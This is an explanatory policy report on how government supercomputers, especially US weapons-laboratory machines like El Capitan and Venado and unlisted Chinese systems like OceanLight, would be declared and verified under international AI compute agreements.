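# Government supercomputers at national laboratories in international AI compute declarations

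## What is a compute declaration, and why are government supercomputers a hard case?

A compute declaration is a formal statement in which a state tells the other parties to an agreement where the large computers on its territory are, how large they are, and possibly what they do. ("Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power.) The idea comes from proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence. No treaty in force appears to require such declarations, and the existing designs come from researchers and advisory bodies, who mostly have commercial data centres in mind. But some large computers are state supercomputers, meaning that a government owns or directs them, whether or not their work is secret. A classified machine is a state supercomputer that runs secret work on a closed network, and some of the largest belong to nuclear weapons laboratories.

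### Why count computers at all

Most proposals for an agreement to limit AI would count computers rather than researchers, data sets or finished models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the usual reasons. The most capable models need enormous computing power, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set, whereas a chip is a physical object that someone has to make, ship, house and cool. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch.

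The relevant chips are AI accelerators, which are processors, usually GPUs, built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. They are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that this makes limits on training practical to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly limit their study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

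Thousands of chips in one place also make a building conspicuous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assesses how visible sites of different sizes are, measured in H100s, an Nvidia accelerator commonly used as a yardstick. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers that looks out of place beside such a small building. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred fit inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt detection threshold rests on one open study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all those below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but they may also do worse against a state that deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

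Searching from outside therefore leaves gaps that paper records do not fill. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company that owned them, but had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. Declarations are an easier way to locate chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under an agreement because states list them on joining, so detection would be needed only for chips missing from the lists.

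### What a state might declare

Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported. A declaration alone proves nothing, so the other parties must check both that the declared computers do what their owner reports and that no undeclared ones exist. Even a party that distrusts the list can use it, because an agreement can treat any unlisted site as a breach, whatever its computers were used for.

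The problem of secret machines depends on how much a state must declare about each computer it lists. At a minimum, it could declare that a large computer exists at certain coordinates. It could add the machine's capacity, such as 4,000 accelerators of a named model. It could also report use, for example that over the past six months 70% of the machine's time went to climate simulation and the rest to training a weather model. (The figures are invented.) The UN Scientific Advisory Board already lists location, capacity and field of application as different things that one might verify, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats finding the chips and checking what they do as two policy goals, each with its own methods.

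Those methods grow more intrusive as the declaration grows fuller. A satellite photograph may be enough to confirm that a large computing centre exists. To confirm its capacity, Scher and Thiergart would send inspectors into the building to count chips and install cameras, so that none leaves unnoticed. Use is harder again. The operator would keep a log of what the chips did, and a verifier would rerun a sample of the logged jobs on hardware that both sides trust, or try to tell training from other work by power draw and network traffic. Capacity cannot stand in for use here, because most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.)

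The UN Scientific Advisory Board believes that even declarations limited to basic facts, such as location or capacity, could inadvertently reveal other strategically sensitive information.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. FLOPs measure the size of a computing job. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

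FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a machine's speed. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a thousand of them reach almost 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At half that peak, a fair allowance for time spent waiting on data, the thousand chips would need about three months for a job the size of DeepSeek-R1, and sixteen chips would need sixteen years. A limit on the speed of unmonitored machines therefore also limits, in practice, the total training that anyone can do on them. But a declaration of capacity doesn't show how many operations a particular job used, because that depends on what ran and for how long.

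Neither figure means much without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses for each value. A 64-bit number stores one third to about sixteen significant digits, while a 16-bit number stores it as 0.33325. Physics simulations mostly need 64 bits because they feed each result into the next step millions of times, and small errors pile up. Training a neural network tolerates lower precision, so AI developers mostly use 16 or 8 bits and get far more operations per second from the same chips.

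Since chips differ in all these respects, analysts express a machine's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. However, Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit precision. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but was 1.5 times as fast at 8 bits would count as 1.5 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method and 1 by the other. Two states with identical machines could therefore honestly report different capacities unless the agreement specified the method.

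### Why the public ranking is no substitute

There is already a public list of large computers, the TOP500, which a group of specialists has published twice a year since 1993. It ranks machines by their speed at solving a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. It shouldn't be read as a ranking of AI power, as the current leader shows.

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s), displacing El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which reached 1.809. On a companion benchmark that allows lower precision for most of the work, El Capitan ranks first with 16.7 exaflop/s and LineShine fourth with 7.92. El Capitan gains a factor of nine from the lower precision because its accelerators have circuits for low-precision arithmetic.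 LineShine has only general-purpose processors, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) explains, and gains a factor of 3.6. Experts interviewed by Reuters also concluded that first place on the list does not make LineShine the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). Even the mixed-precision test is only a proxy for AI performance, since it involves solving equations rather than training a model.

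The ranking is also voluntary, so operators can stay off it, a choice that a declaration would take away. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, names the clusters in China's national laboratories and a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois among those whose operators submit no results. Commercial AI sites are mostly absent too. The two largest that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, together hold the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Neither is in the top ten, which TOP500 (2026) reported unchanged in November.

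### The weapons laboratory's computer

A national laboratory is a research institution that a government funds for work it considers important to the country, from particle physics to weapons. The best-known US national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which pays universities and companies to run most of them. Within that department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so the NNSA relies on simulation and laboratory experiments to maintain the stockpile, a programme known as stockpile stewardship. It buys some of the fastest computers in the world to run these simulations.

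Whether a supercomputer is secret depends on how the laboratory runs it and has little to do with how the manufacturer built it. According to Capacity Media's *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500*, the NNSA's simulation programme pays for El Capitan, which the government uses to check the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile, while Tuolumne, a smaller machine of similar design, is used for research on climate change, energy security and cancer drugs. A classified machine is on an isolated network and open only to people with a security clearance, while an unclassified one can serve university researchers over the internet.

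A classified machine is not necessarily hidden. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists El Capitan's speed, number of cores and site, which it gives as "DOE/NNSA/LLNL", the initials of the Department of Energy, its nuclear weapons agency and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The United States has therefore already published that the machine exists, where it is and a good part of its capacity. El Capitan also draws nearly 30 megawatts, three times the level at which satellites reliably find data centres. Other classified machines are more obscure, especially in China, and a smaller one on a large military site might go unnoticed.

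Outsiders cannot see what a government supercomputer is being used for. El Capitan's accelerators are AMD's MI300A, and the Italian energy company Eni has built its newest supercomputer on the same chip and the same HPE platform. AMD also sells close relatives of that chip to AI companies. The hardware therefore does not show whether a machine is simulating a warhead or training a language model, and the same machine can switch from one to the other within a week. Capacity Media reports that El Capitan is also used to train AI models, some of them in classified projects. Nor are such machines small enough to leave out of declarations. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three set a computing speed above which a cluster would need a licence or monitoring. The highest of these thresholds is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which each of the five fastest machines on the TOP500 reaches even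 in 64-bit arithmetic. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of what it covers.

Government supercomputers are a hard case because a rival's reasonable demand for verification conflicts with a laboratory's reasonable demand for secrecy. A rival state that has given up large training runs will want to know that the other side is not conducting one at a weapons laboratory. The laboratory holds design information that its government has guarded since the 1940s, and the methods that would settle the rival's doubts (inspectors at the racks, cameras in the hall, logs of every job) are the ones most likely to expose it. Commercial secrets raise a similar difficulty at an AI company's data centre, but a company can be compensated, or compelled by its own government. No outside authority can compel a nuclear-weapon state to open its weapons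 programme. The technical literature has not addressed much of this. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly set aside legal and sovereignty objections, and add that these may limit verification before the technical constraints do.

Negotiators have three broad options. They could require each state to declare the capacity and use of its classified machines in the same detail as for any other large computer. They could let each state leave out the classified machines it reserves for national security. Or they could let each state keep its classified machines closed to inspectors as long as their combined capacity stays below an agreed ceiling.

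## What do the US weapons laboratories' supercomputers do, and how much of it is AI?

Three NNSA laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons: Lawrence Livermore in California, and Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico. Their supercomputers mostly run physics simulations. AI is a newer use that is growing quickly, but I found no published figure for its share of machine time.

### The machines

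El Capitan, at Livermore, is by far the largest machine in service, and all three laboratories use it. It has about 44,000 accelerators, according to SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization*, and a peak speed of 2.79 exaflop/s, which Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024) puts at more than 22 times that of Sierra, an earlier Livermore machine. (The lower figure in the TOP500 ranking is its measured speed.)

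The same purchase brought Livermore several smaller machines, which are on three networks with different levels of secrecy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Using El Capitan Systems* lists Tuolumne, a tenth of El Capitan's size, on the network for outside collaborators, RZAdams on a restricted network and Tenaya on the classified network. Tenaya fills a single rack but is fast enough to rank in the top 250 of the TOP500 list. Lynx, a more conventional cluster of 952 nodes (individual computers) with Intel Xeon processors, entered production in June 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026).

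Los Alamos is about to replace much of its equipment. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two new machines in October 2025: Mission, which will replace the current Crossroads and do only classified work, and Vision, which will be open to unclassified work. Their funding still depended on Congress at the time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) adds a third, Veritas, for the laboratory's own research programme. The first part of Mission, called Starlight, has two racks with 72 Nvidia GPUs each and should arrive before the end of 2026.

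| Machine | Laboratory | Secrecy | Chips | In service | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | Classified since March 2025 | About 44,000 AMD MI300A | 2024 | Stockpile simulation |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | Unclassified | AMD MI300A | 2025 | Open research |
| Lynx | Livermore | Some classified work | Intel Xeon | 2026 | Stockpile simulation |
| Crossroads | Los Alamos | Classified | General-purpose (x86) processors | Until Mission replaces it | Stockpile simulation |
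| Venado | Los Alamos | Classified since 2025 | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper and 920 Grace CPU superchips | 2024 | AI and simulation for national security |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Classified | Nvidia Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs | 2027 (planned) | Stockpile simulation, with AI |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Unclassified | Nvidia Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs | 2027 or 2028 (planned) | Basic science and AI |
| Veritas | Los Alamos | Not stated | Nvidia Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs | With Mission and Vision (planned) | The laboratory's own research programme |
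| NextSilicon test system | Sandia | Not stated | NextSilicon Maverick-2 | On trial in 2026 | Test of new chips for simulation |

Electrical power would be the most useful figure for an analyst with satellite photographs. El Capitan's power figure is public, but Los Alamos's announcements of Venado, Mission and Vision don't give one. The table is also far from complete. Los Alamos recently moved seven production clusters, with more than 11,000 nodes in total, to new management software, and ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI* notes that these make up most of its production computing. A complete American declaration would therefore have to include many machines that get little press coverage.

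### What stockpile stewardship computes

Without explosive tests, the laboratories have to calculate whether a weapon would still work as its plutonium ages, and how a modernised one would behave. They also simulate the conditions a warhead might encounter in use. Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026) gives two examples from Sandia: a hypersonic nuclear weapon moving through the atmosphere, and one warhead detonating near another.

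A simulation of this kind typically divides the object into small zones and stores a few numbers for each, such as density, temperature and velocity. The program calculates how each zone affects its neighbours over a tiny interval, updates the numbers and repeats. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes an unclassified example in which Ares, a Livermore code, used 97.5 billion zones to model the mixing that begins when a light fluid pushes against a heavier one while both converge on a centre. Ares worked four times as fast on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes as on 4,096 of Sierra's.

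The laboratories keep buying larger machines because more detailed simulations require much more computation. Halving the width of the zones in a three-dimensional model produces eight times as many zones and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows sixteenfold. Brad Wallin, who runs Livermore's weapons programme, told SIGNAL Media that El Capitan is about 20 times as fast as its predecessor and lets designers work through three-dimensional versions of a design much more quickly.

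The long chain of small steps also explains the need for 64-bit arithmetic. Suppose a quantity starts at 10 and rises by 0.001 at each of a thousand steps, so it should end at 11. In one common 16-bit format, the numbers a computer can store near 10 are about 0.008 apart, so every addition rounds back to 10 and the total never changes. In 64-bit arithmetic, the total is 11, correct to at least eleven decimal places.

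Chip makers now earn most of their money from AI, which has little use for such precision. Reuters reports that the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has fallen by some measures, and that Sandia's computing managers are unsure where to find suitable chips. Sandia is therefore testing processors from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. The processors passed a set of general tests in May 2026, and the laboratory was to decide in the autumn whether to try them on problems closer to weapons work. The company claims a tenfold advantage over the best GPUs, but Hackaday's *NextSilicon’s Maverick-2* (2026) notes that it keeps the chip's internals secret, so outsiders have little evidence beyond the company's publicity.

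Los Alamos has chosen the same Rubin GPUs for Mission but will add 2,300 standalone Vera CPUs, according to NVIDIA. The company says that in the laboratory's early tests, Vera ran a heat-transfer simulation more than three times as fast as the processors in Crossroads. Many of these CPUs will presumably take over the simulations that Crossroads runs now, which would leave more of the GPUs free for AI.

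### How the laboratories use AI

Wallin told SIGNAL Media that Livermore did not buy El Capitan for AI. He said the machine had turned out to be useful for exploring AI techniques, which his staff were only just starting to do.

The use of AI closest to the laboratories' older work is the surrogate model, a neural network that replaces a slow part of a simulation. For example, calculating how readily a hot metal absorbs radiation in every zone could take up most of a simulation's run time. Staff first do this calculation for many thousands of combinations of temperature and density, then train a network on the results until it predicts them closely. The simulation then uses the network in place of the calculation. The network is fast but unreliable outside the range of its training examples, so the laboratory still needs the full calculation as a check. This fits the plan in Lawrence Livermore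 National Laboratory (2025) for El Capitan to run two- and three-dimensional simulations together with large machine-learning tools.

A more ambitious use of AI is the foundation model, which developers train on a broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks. In science the data may be protein sequences or the results of past simulations instead of text. NNSA (2025) lists foundation models among the purposes of Vision, the unclassified machine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that a team it led used El Capitan to speed up the prediction of protein structures. Of the laboratories' uses of AI, training large foundation models would come closest to what an AI company does, and so to what a limit on training would restrict.

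An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. At a weapons laboratory, it might write the input file for a simulation, submit the job, read the result, change the design and try again. Los Alamos has built such an agent, URSA, which NVIDIA says runs on Venado and will soon run on Mission and Vision. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offers its users OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what an agent can reach. Livermore's page about these tools has renamed AI "SI", for "super intelligence", and lists ordinary programming tools under that label, whereas MIRI uses the word to mean something else. Agents may well increase the amount of both simulation and AI, since each idea they test is another job for the supercomputer.

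### Commercial models on classified networks

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced an agreement in January 2025 to install one of the company's o-series reasoning models on Venado for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. Venado was still doing unclassified research at the time, but by August it had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). This was the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security work on a government computer of this kind. The laboratory listed plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats among the subjects Venado would be used to study.

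OpenAI had already trained o3, so Venado needs only enough capacity to run it for the researchers. Running a model can take very little hardware. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's classified network has its own language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which the laboratory says runs on four H100s. On their own, these would fall well below the 16 H100-equivalents at which MIRI's draft agreement starts to cover a cluster.

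Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses Llama for classified work because its security rules bar classified data from the central service that gives staff access to commercial models. Staff instead rely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so the laboratory can run a copy inside its own network. The Energy Department forbids DeepSeek's models on all its equipment. Files can also cross from the unclassified networks to the classified ones over one-way links. A model trained on an unclassified network can therefore be moved to a classified machine, and other states would have no obvious way to notice.

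In June 2026 the secret work also spread beyond the laboratories' own supercomputers. NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, that may process Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category for secret information about the design and production of nuclear weapons. The service was the first cloud authorised to do this across the agency, and its permitted uses include advanced computing and simulation. The announcement does not give its size or location. An agreement would have to cover computers that a government directs as well as those it owns, because otherwise a state could move secret work to a contractor's data centre and leave that centre off its declaration.

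### El Capitan's months in the open

El Capitan was unclassified at first. The supplier, HPE, installed it in spring 2024, and Livermore accepted the finished system that October. LeGendre and Bertsch record that the first users worked on an unclassified network. Pleasanton Weekly's *The fastest in the world* (2025) describes how researchers used this period to study fusion ignition and to simulate air flowing past a complicated shape at three times the speed of sound, for comparison with a wind tunnel experiment.

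On 13 March 2025, England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025) told users in *El Capitan Systems* that El Capitan would start moving to the classified network on 17 March. The main file system would be empty after the move, and regular production work would start in September. Early tasks after the move included finishing entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, a public award for supercomputing research, so the classified machine did some work that its users meant to publish.

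Venado also moved to the secure network after spending its first year on open science. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) explains that the laboratory had always planned this move. An agreement that exempted classified machines would have covered El Capitan in February 2025 but no longer by April. Other states would at least have had its specifications from the open period, but they might not have them for a machine that went straight on to a closed network, as Mission may at Los Alamos.

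### The Genesis Mission and the open laboratories

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. It links the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies through a shared computing platform (Jamison 2026, *NNSA’s Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission*). Much of the work is civilian. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in the $5 billion programme, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*).

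The programme also has a weapons side. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* quotes a talk in which Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, described his part in the programme as "to run the dark side of that". The new secret cloud will host the agency's first Genesis work. One early result is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that the agency developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. NNSA (2026) presents this approach as a faster and cheaper way to get from design to flight test.

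The department's open science laboratories are also buying large accelerator systems from many of the same suppliers. HPE, which is building Mission and Vision, is also building a supercomputer called Discovery and an AI cluster called Lux at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, according to Lockwood. Dell, whose servers make up Lynx, is building Doudna at Berkeley with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, for AI training as well as physics. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory* reports that Nvidia says it has won seven contracts from the department. Exchange Monitor's *White House requests $32.8 billion for NNSA in fiscal 2027 topline* reports that the White House has asked Congress for $1.2 billion for AI in the 2027 budget, partly for supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, so more purchases may follow.

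These ties make it hard to separate the weapons machines from the open ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects Vision to have AI capabilities similar to those of Mission, its classified counterpart, so a rival that saw Vision's specifications would know roughly what Mission could do. Because the machines share a platform, the government could also do much of its AI training on open machines and send only the finished model to the classified ones.

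### How much of the machine time goes to AI

*Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) surveys Livermore's AI services, from hardware for training models on the laboratory's own data to a container for Genesis agents, but gives no figure for AI's share of machine time. No figure has surfaced for Los Alamos or Sandia either. Indirect evidence suggests that simulation still takes most of the time on the machines the laboratories bought for it. Matt Leininger, a senior computing strategist at Livermore, told Nextgov/FCW that conventional computing would be the "bread and butter" of Lynx and that the laboratory was still working out how to fit AI into it. Wallin's remarks about El Capitan support the same conclusion.

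Venado is the classified machine with the clearest AI role, but it is small. If Venado ran only AI and El Capitan ran only simulations, AI would occupy about one in eighteen of the two machines' accelerators. If El Capitan spent even a tenth of its time on AI, that would equal about 4,400 accelerators running around the clock, more than Venado has in total. The AI share therefore depends far more on El Capitan's schedule than on the publicized use of OpenAI's models.

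Spending is a rougher guide and a poor measure of machine time, because the laboratories can run AI on computers that they bought for simulation. A July 2025 law gave the NNSA $115 million for AI, according to the agency. That is about 3% of the $3.9 billion that the agency received under the same law, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

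The next machines will probably shift the balance toward AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects each CPU in Mission and Vision to be over three times as fast as one in Crossroads, and each GPU to have over twelve times the AI performance of one in Venado. These are design targets, and the laboratory could still use Mission mostly for simulation.

Any published share would also depend on what the laboratory counted as AI. A weapons simulation might call an AI surrogate model a million times and still be recorded as one simulation job. An AI agent might spend a minute choosing a design and then start a simulation that ran all night, which could be counted as AI or as simulation. Two states with the same workload could therefore truthfully declare 10% and 40% AI under different definitions.

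## How do outsiders know about China's unlisted supercomputers?

Outsiders know about two Chinese supercomputers, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from research papers, leaks to the trade press and remarks by a few specialists. Both had probably passed one exaflop/s by the end of 2021, before any machine on the TOP500, but their operators submitted neither to the ranking. Chinese institutions publish much less about their large machines than the US weapons laboratories, which publish the names, sites and chips of most of theirs, including classified ones.

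### Who runs the machines

Most of the large Chinese machines that outsiders can name are at national supercomputing centres, which serve universities, companies and public bodies. Data Center Dynamics counted eight such centres in November 2021, with two more on the way. The centres depend on a few developers. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology built Sunway TaihuLight, which is at the Wuxi centre and led the TOP500 in 2016 and 2017, according to *MD Simulation of Hundred-Billion-Metal-Atom Cascade Collision on Sunway Taihulight* (2021). The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built Tianhe-3, as Tom's Hardware notes in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, and the machine belongs to the Tianjin centre. The Chinese Academy of Sciences backs another developer, Sugon.

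NUDT is openly a university of the People's Liberation Army. But knowing who built a machine doesn't show what it is used for, and the Tianjin centre also serves civilian researchers. Much less is public about the Sunway developers. The clearest allegations that they and several of the national centres do military work come from US export-control notices, which include little of the supporting evidence.

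The China Academy of Engineering Physics designs the country's nuclear warheads. China has not tested one since 1996, so the academy presumably needs simulation for the same reasons as Livermore and Los Alamos. But the main published accounts of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 do not name the academy as an owner or user, and it appears to publish no specifications for its own computers comparable to those for El Capitan.

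### How word got out

An early public sign of OceanLight was a physics paper, *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System*, which appeared in August 2021. It mentioned a new Sunway supercomputer and described its processor as having six groups of cores, each with one management core and 64 computing cores.

By then the trade press had known about the machine for months. In April a contact at a Chinese facility had told The Next Platform, off the record, that two machines had passed one exaflop/s on the TOP500's benchmark in March. The contact was unhappy that so much engineering would go unrecognised abroad. The publication gathered more details and ran the story in October, crediting each machine with about 1.05 exaflop/s out of a theoretical peak of about 1.3.

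David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave more details at a supercomputing conference that November. According to Data Center Dynamics, he repeated the figures for OceanLight but raised those for Tianhe-3 to 1.3 exaflop/s, with a peak of 1.7. The figures changed because Tianhe-3's builders had only just finished it, and he had heard the new benchmark result two days earlier. He also named the machine's chips, an Arm-based Phytium processor and a Matrix accelerator. The trade publication HPCwire reported that several sources had confirmed the main points.

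Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500 and introduced its benchmark, was more careful about speed. In 2022 he told the South China Morning Post, for *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, that the machines existed and that researchers had published work done on them. But he had received no benchmark results, so their performance "remains a mystery". A year later, in remarks that Tom's Hardware quotes in *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*, he said that the Chinese had not run the benchmarks, which contradicts the 2021 leaks. The simplest explanation is that the operators ran the test and kept the results to themselves. If so, Dongarra can vouch for the machines' existence, but the evidence for their benchmark speed is still what unnamed people told a journalist and Kahaner.

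Those people may have wanted the news to spread. The Next Platform suggested that prize papers and leaked benchmark results served as a "soft announce" that gave the engineers some credit without an official entry. Dongarra thought that officially ranking a Chinese machine first might provoke further US trade restrictions. The reluctance to submit entries goes back at least to 2019. HPCwire reported that two Chinese systems of about 260 and 315 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s), either of which would have ranked first, were provisionally entered in the TOP500 that year and withdrawn before publication.

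### Working out OceanLight's speed

The papers allow a calculation that does not depend on the leaks. The most useful paper won the Gordon Bell Prize in 2021. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports using OceanLight to simulate random quantum circuits, a type of problem on which Google had claimed an enormous advantage for its Sycamore quantum processor. Google had said that Sycamore took 200 seconds and that a conventional supercomputer would take 10,000 years. OceanLight took 304 seconds. For a larger circuit of 100 qubits, the team used 107,520 nodes with one processor each, for a total of 41,932,800 cores.

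A machine's theoretical peak is the product of four numbers:

nodes × computing cores per node × operations per core per cycle × cycles per second

Each processor has 390 cores, but six of them mainly manage the others, which leaves 384 for arithmetic. *TensorMD* (2023), a paper on simulating atoms with machine learning, reports that each core handles 512 bits at a time, or eight 64-bit numbers. If a core can multiply and add in a single step, as most modern processors can, it performs 16 operations per cycle. The usual figure for the clock rate is 2.25 billion cycles per second (2.25 GHz). Multiplying 384 by 16 and by 2.25 billion gives 13.824 trillion operations per second for each node. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports exactly this peak, so the assumption about multiplying and adding is probably right. With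 107,520 nodes, the machine has a peak of 1.486 exaflop/s.

Sources disagree about both the number of nodes and the clock rate:

| Nodes | Clock rate | Calculated 64-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 107,520 | 2.25 GHz | 1.486 exaflop/s |
| 107,250 | 2.25 GHz | 1.483 exaflop/s |
| 107,136 | 2.25 GHz | 1.481 exaflop/s |
| 102,400 | 2.25 GHz | 1.416 exaflop/s |
| 107,520 | 2.15 GHz | 1.420 exaflop/s |

Choosing among the three highest node counts changes the answer by less than 0.5 per cent, and 107,250 looks like 107,520 with two digits swapped. Using the flame paper's count of 102,400 makes a bigger difference. TaihuLight has 1,024 nodes in each cabinet, and if OceanLight has the same layout, 102,400 nodes would fill 100 cabinets and 107,520 would fill 105. The flame researchers may have rounded, or the operators may have set five cabinets aside. *Towards Exascale Computation for Turbomachinery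 Flows* (2023) says only that the machine has over 100,000 processors.

The lower clock rate comes from *TensorMD*, which also calls the processor SW39000, while other papers call it SW26010-Pro. The lower rate might be a mistake, but Liu and colleagues give two different peaks for the same third of a processor, 4.7 and 4.4 trillion operations per second. A clock rate of 2.15 GHz yields 4.4 trillion, and 2.25 GHz yields almost 4.7 trillion if the management cores are included. Perhaps the operators ran the machine at both speeds.

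The team's measured performance is consistent with these peaks. OceanLight sustained 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which is 79 to 85% of the 1.42 to 1.52 exaflop/s peak that the paper's own figures imply. That efficiency is high but believable for a program that mostly multiplies matrices. With a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit numbers, it sustained 4.4 exaflop/s, about three quarters of the 16-bit peak of 5.9 exaflop/s that the flame paper's figure per node implies. The team counted the operations in two ways and reported the lower count. The other count, from the processor's counters, was 10 to 20% higher.

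The leaked peak of 1.3 exaflop/s fits less well, as it is about an eighth below the calculated peak. A peak that low would require only 94,000 nodes, or a clock rate just under 2 GHz. The first benchmark may have run on part of the machine or at reduced speed, or the leak may have been imprecise. An outsider could reasonably conclude that OceanLight's 64-bit peak is between 1.3 and 1.5 exaflop/s, probably in the upper half of that range.

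OceanLight's location is less certain than its speed. Some accounts place it in Wuxi, where many of the prize paper's authors work, and others in Qingdao, about 500 kilometres to the north. The location does not affect the calculation, but it matters for a compute declaration, which starts with the machine's address. The authors' own addresses do not reveal where the machine is, because scientists can use it remotely.

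### The third system and LineShine

In 2021 Kahaner also described a third exascale machine, which Sugon was to install at the national centre in Shenzhen in 2022. Its target was two exaflop/s, and it was to use processors from Hygon, which made AMD designs under licence until US restrictions ended the partnership. Kahaner expected a delay. In 2023 Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the machine had apparently come online. Outsiders did not know which processors it used, and no team had entered work done on it for the Gordon Bell Prize.

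The Shenzhen centre put LineShine, a two-exaflop/s machine that currently leads the TOP500, on the list in June 2026. LineShine does not appear to be the third system, completed late. Dongarra (2026) says in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that hardware development started in 2023, and credits the design to the centre and the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, with unnamed partners. The processors are Arm-based, unlike the ones Hygon made from AMD's designs. Either the 2023 report was wrong, or Shenzhen has another large machine that its operators have never described.

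LineShine also appeared in the scientific literature before the list. In August 2025 the flame paper described tests on an "LS pilot system" of 256 nodes, each with two LX2 processors. The paper said that the pair had "over 256" cores; the actual number is 608. Harold, writing for Jon Peddie Research, notes that the firm reported the full machine's unveiling in May 2026, a month before the ranking came out.

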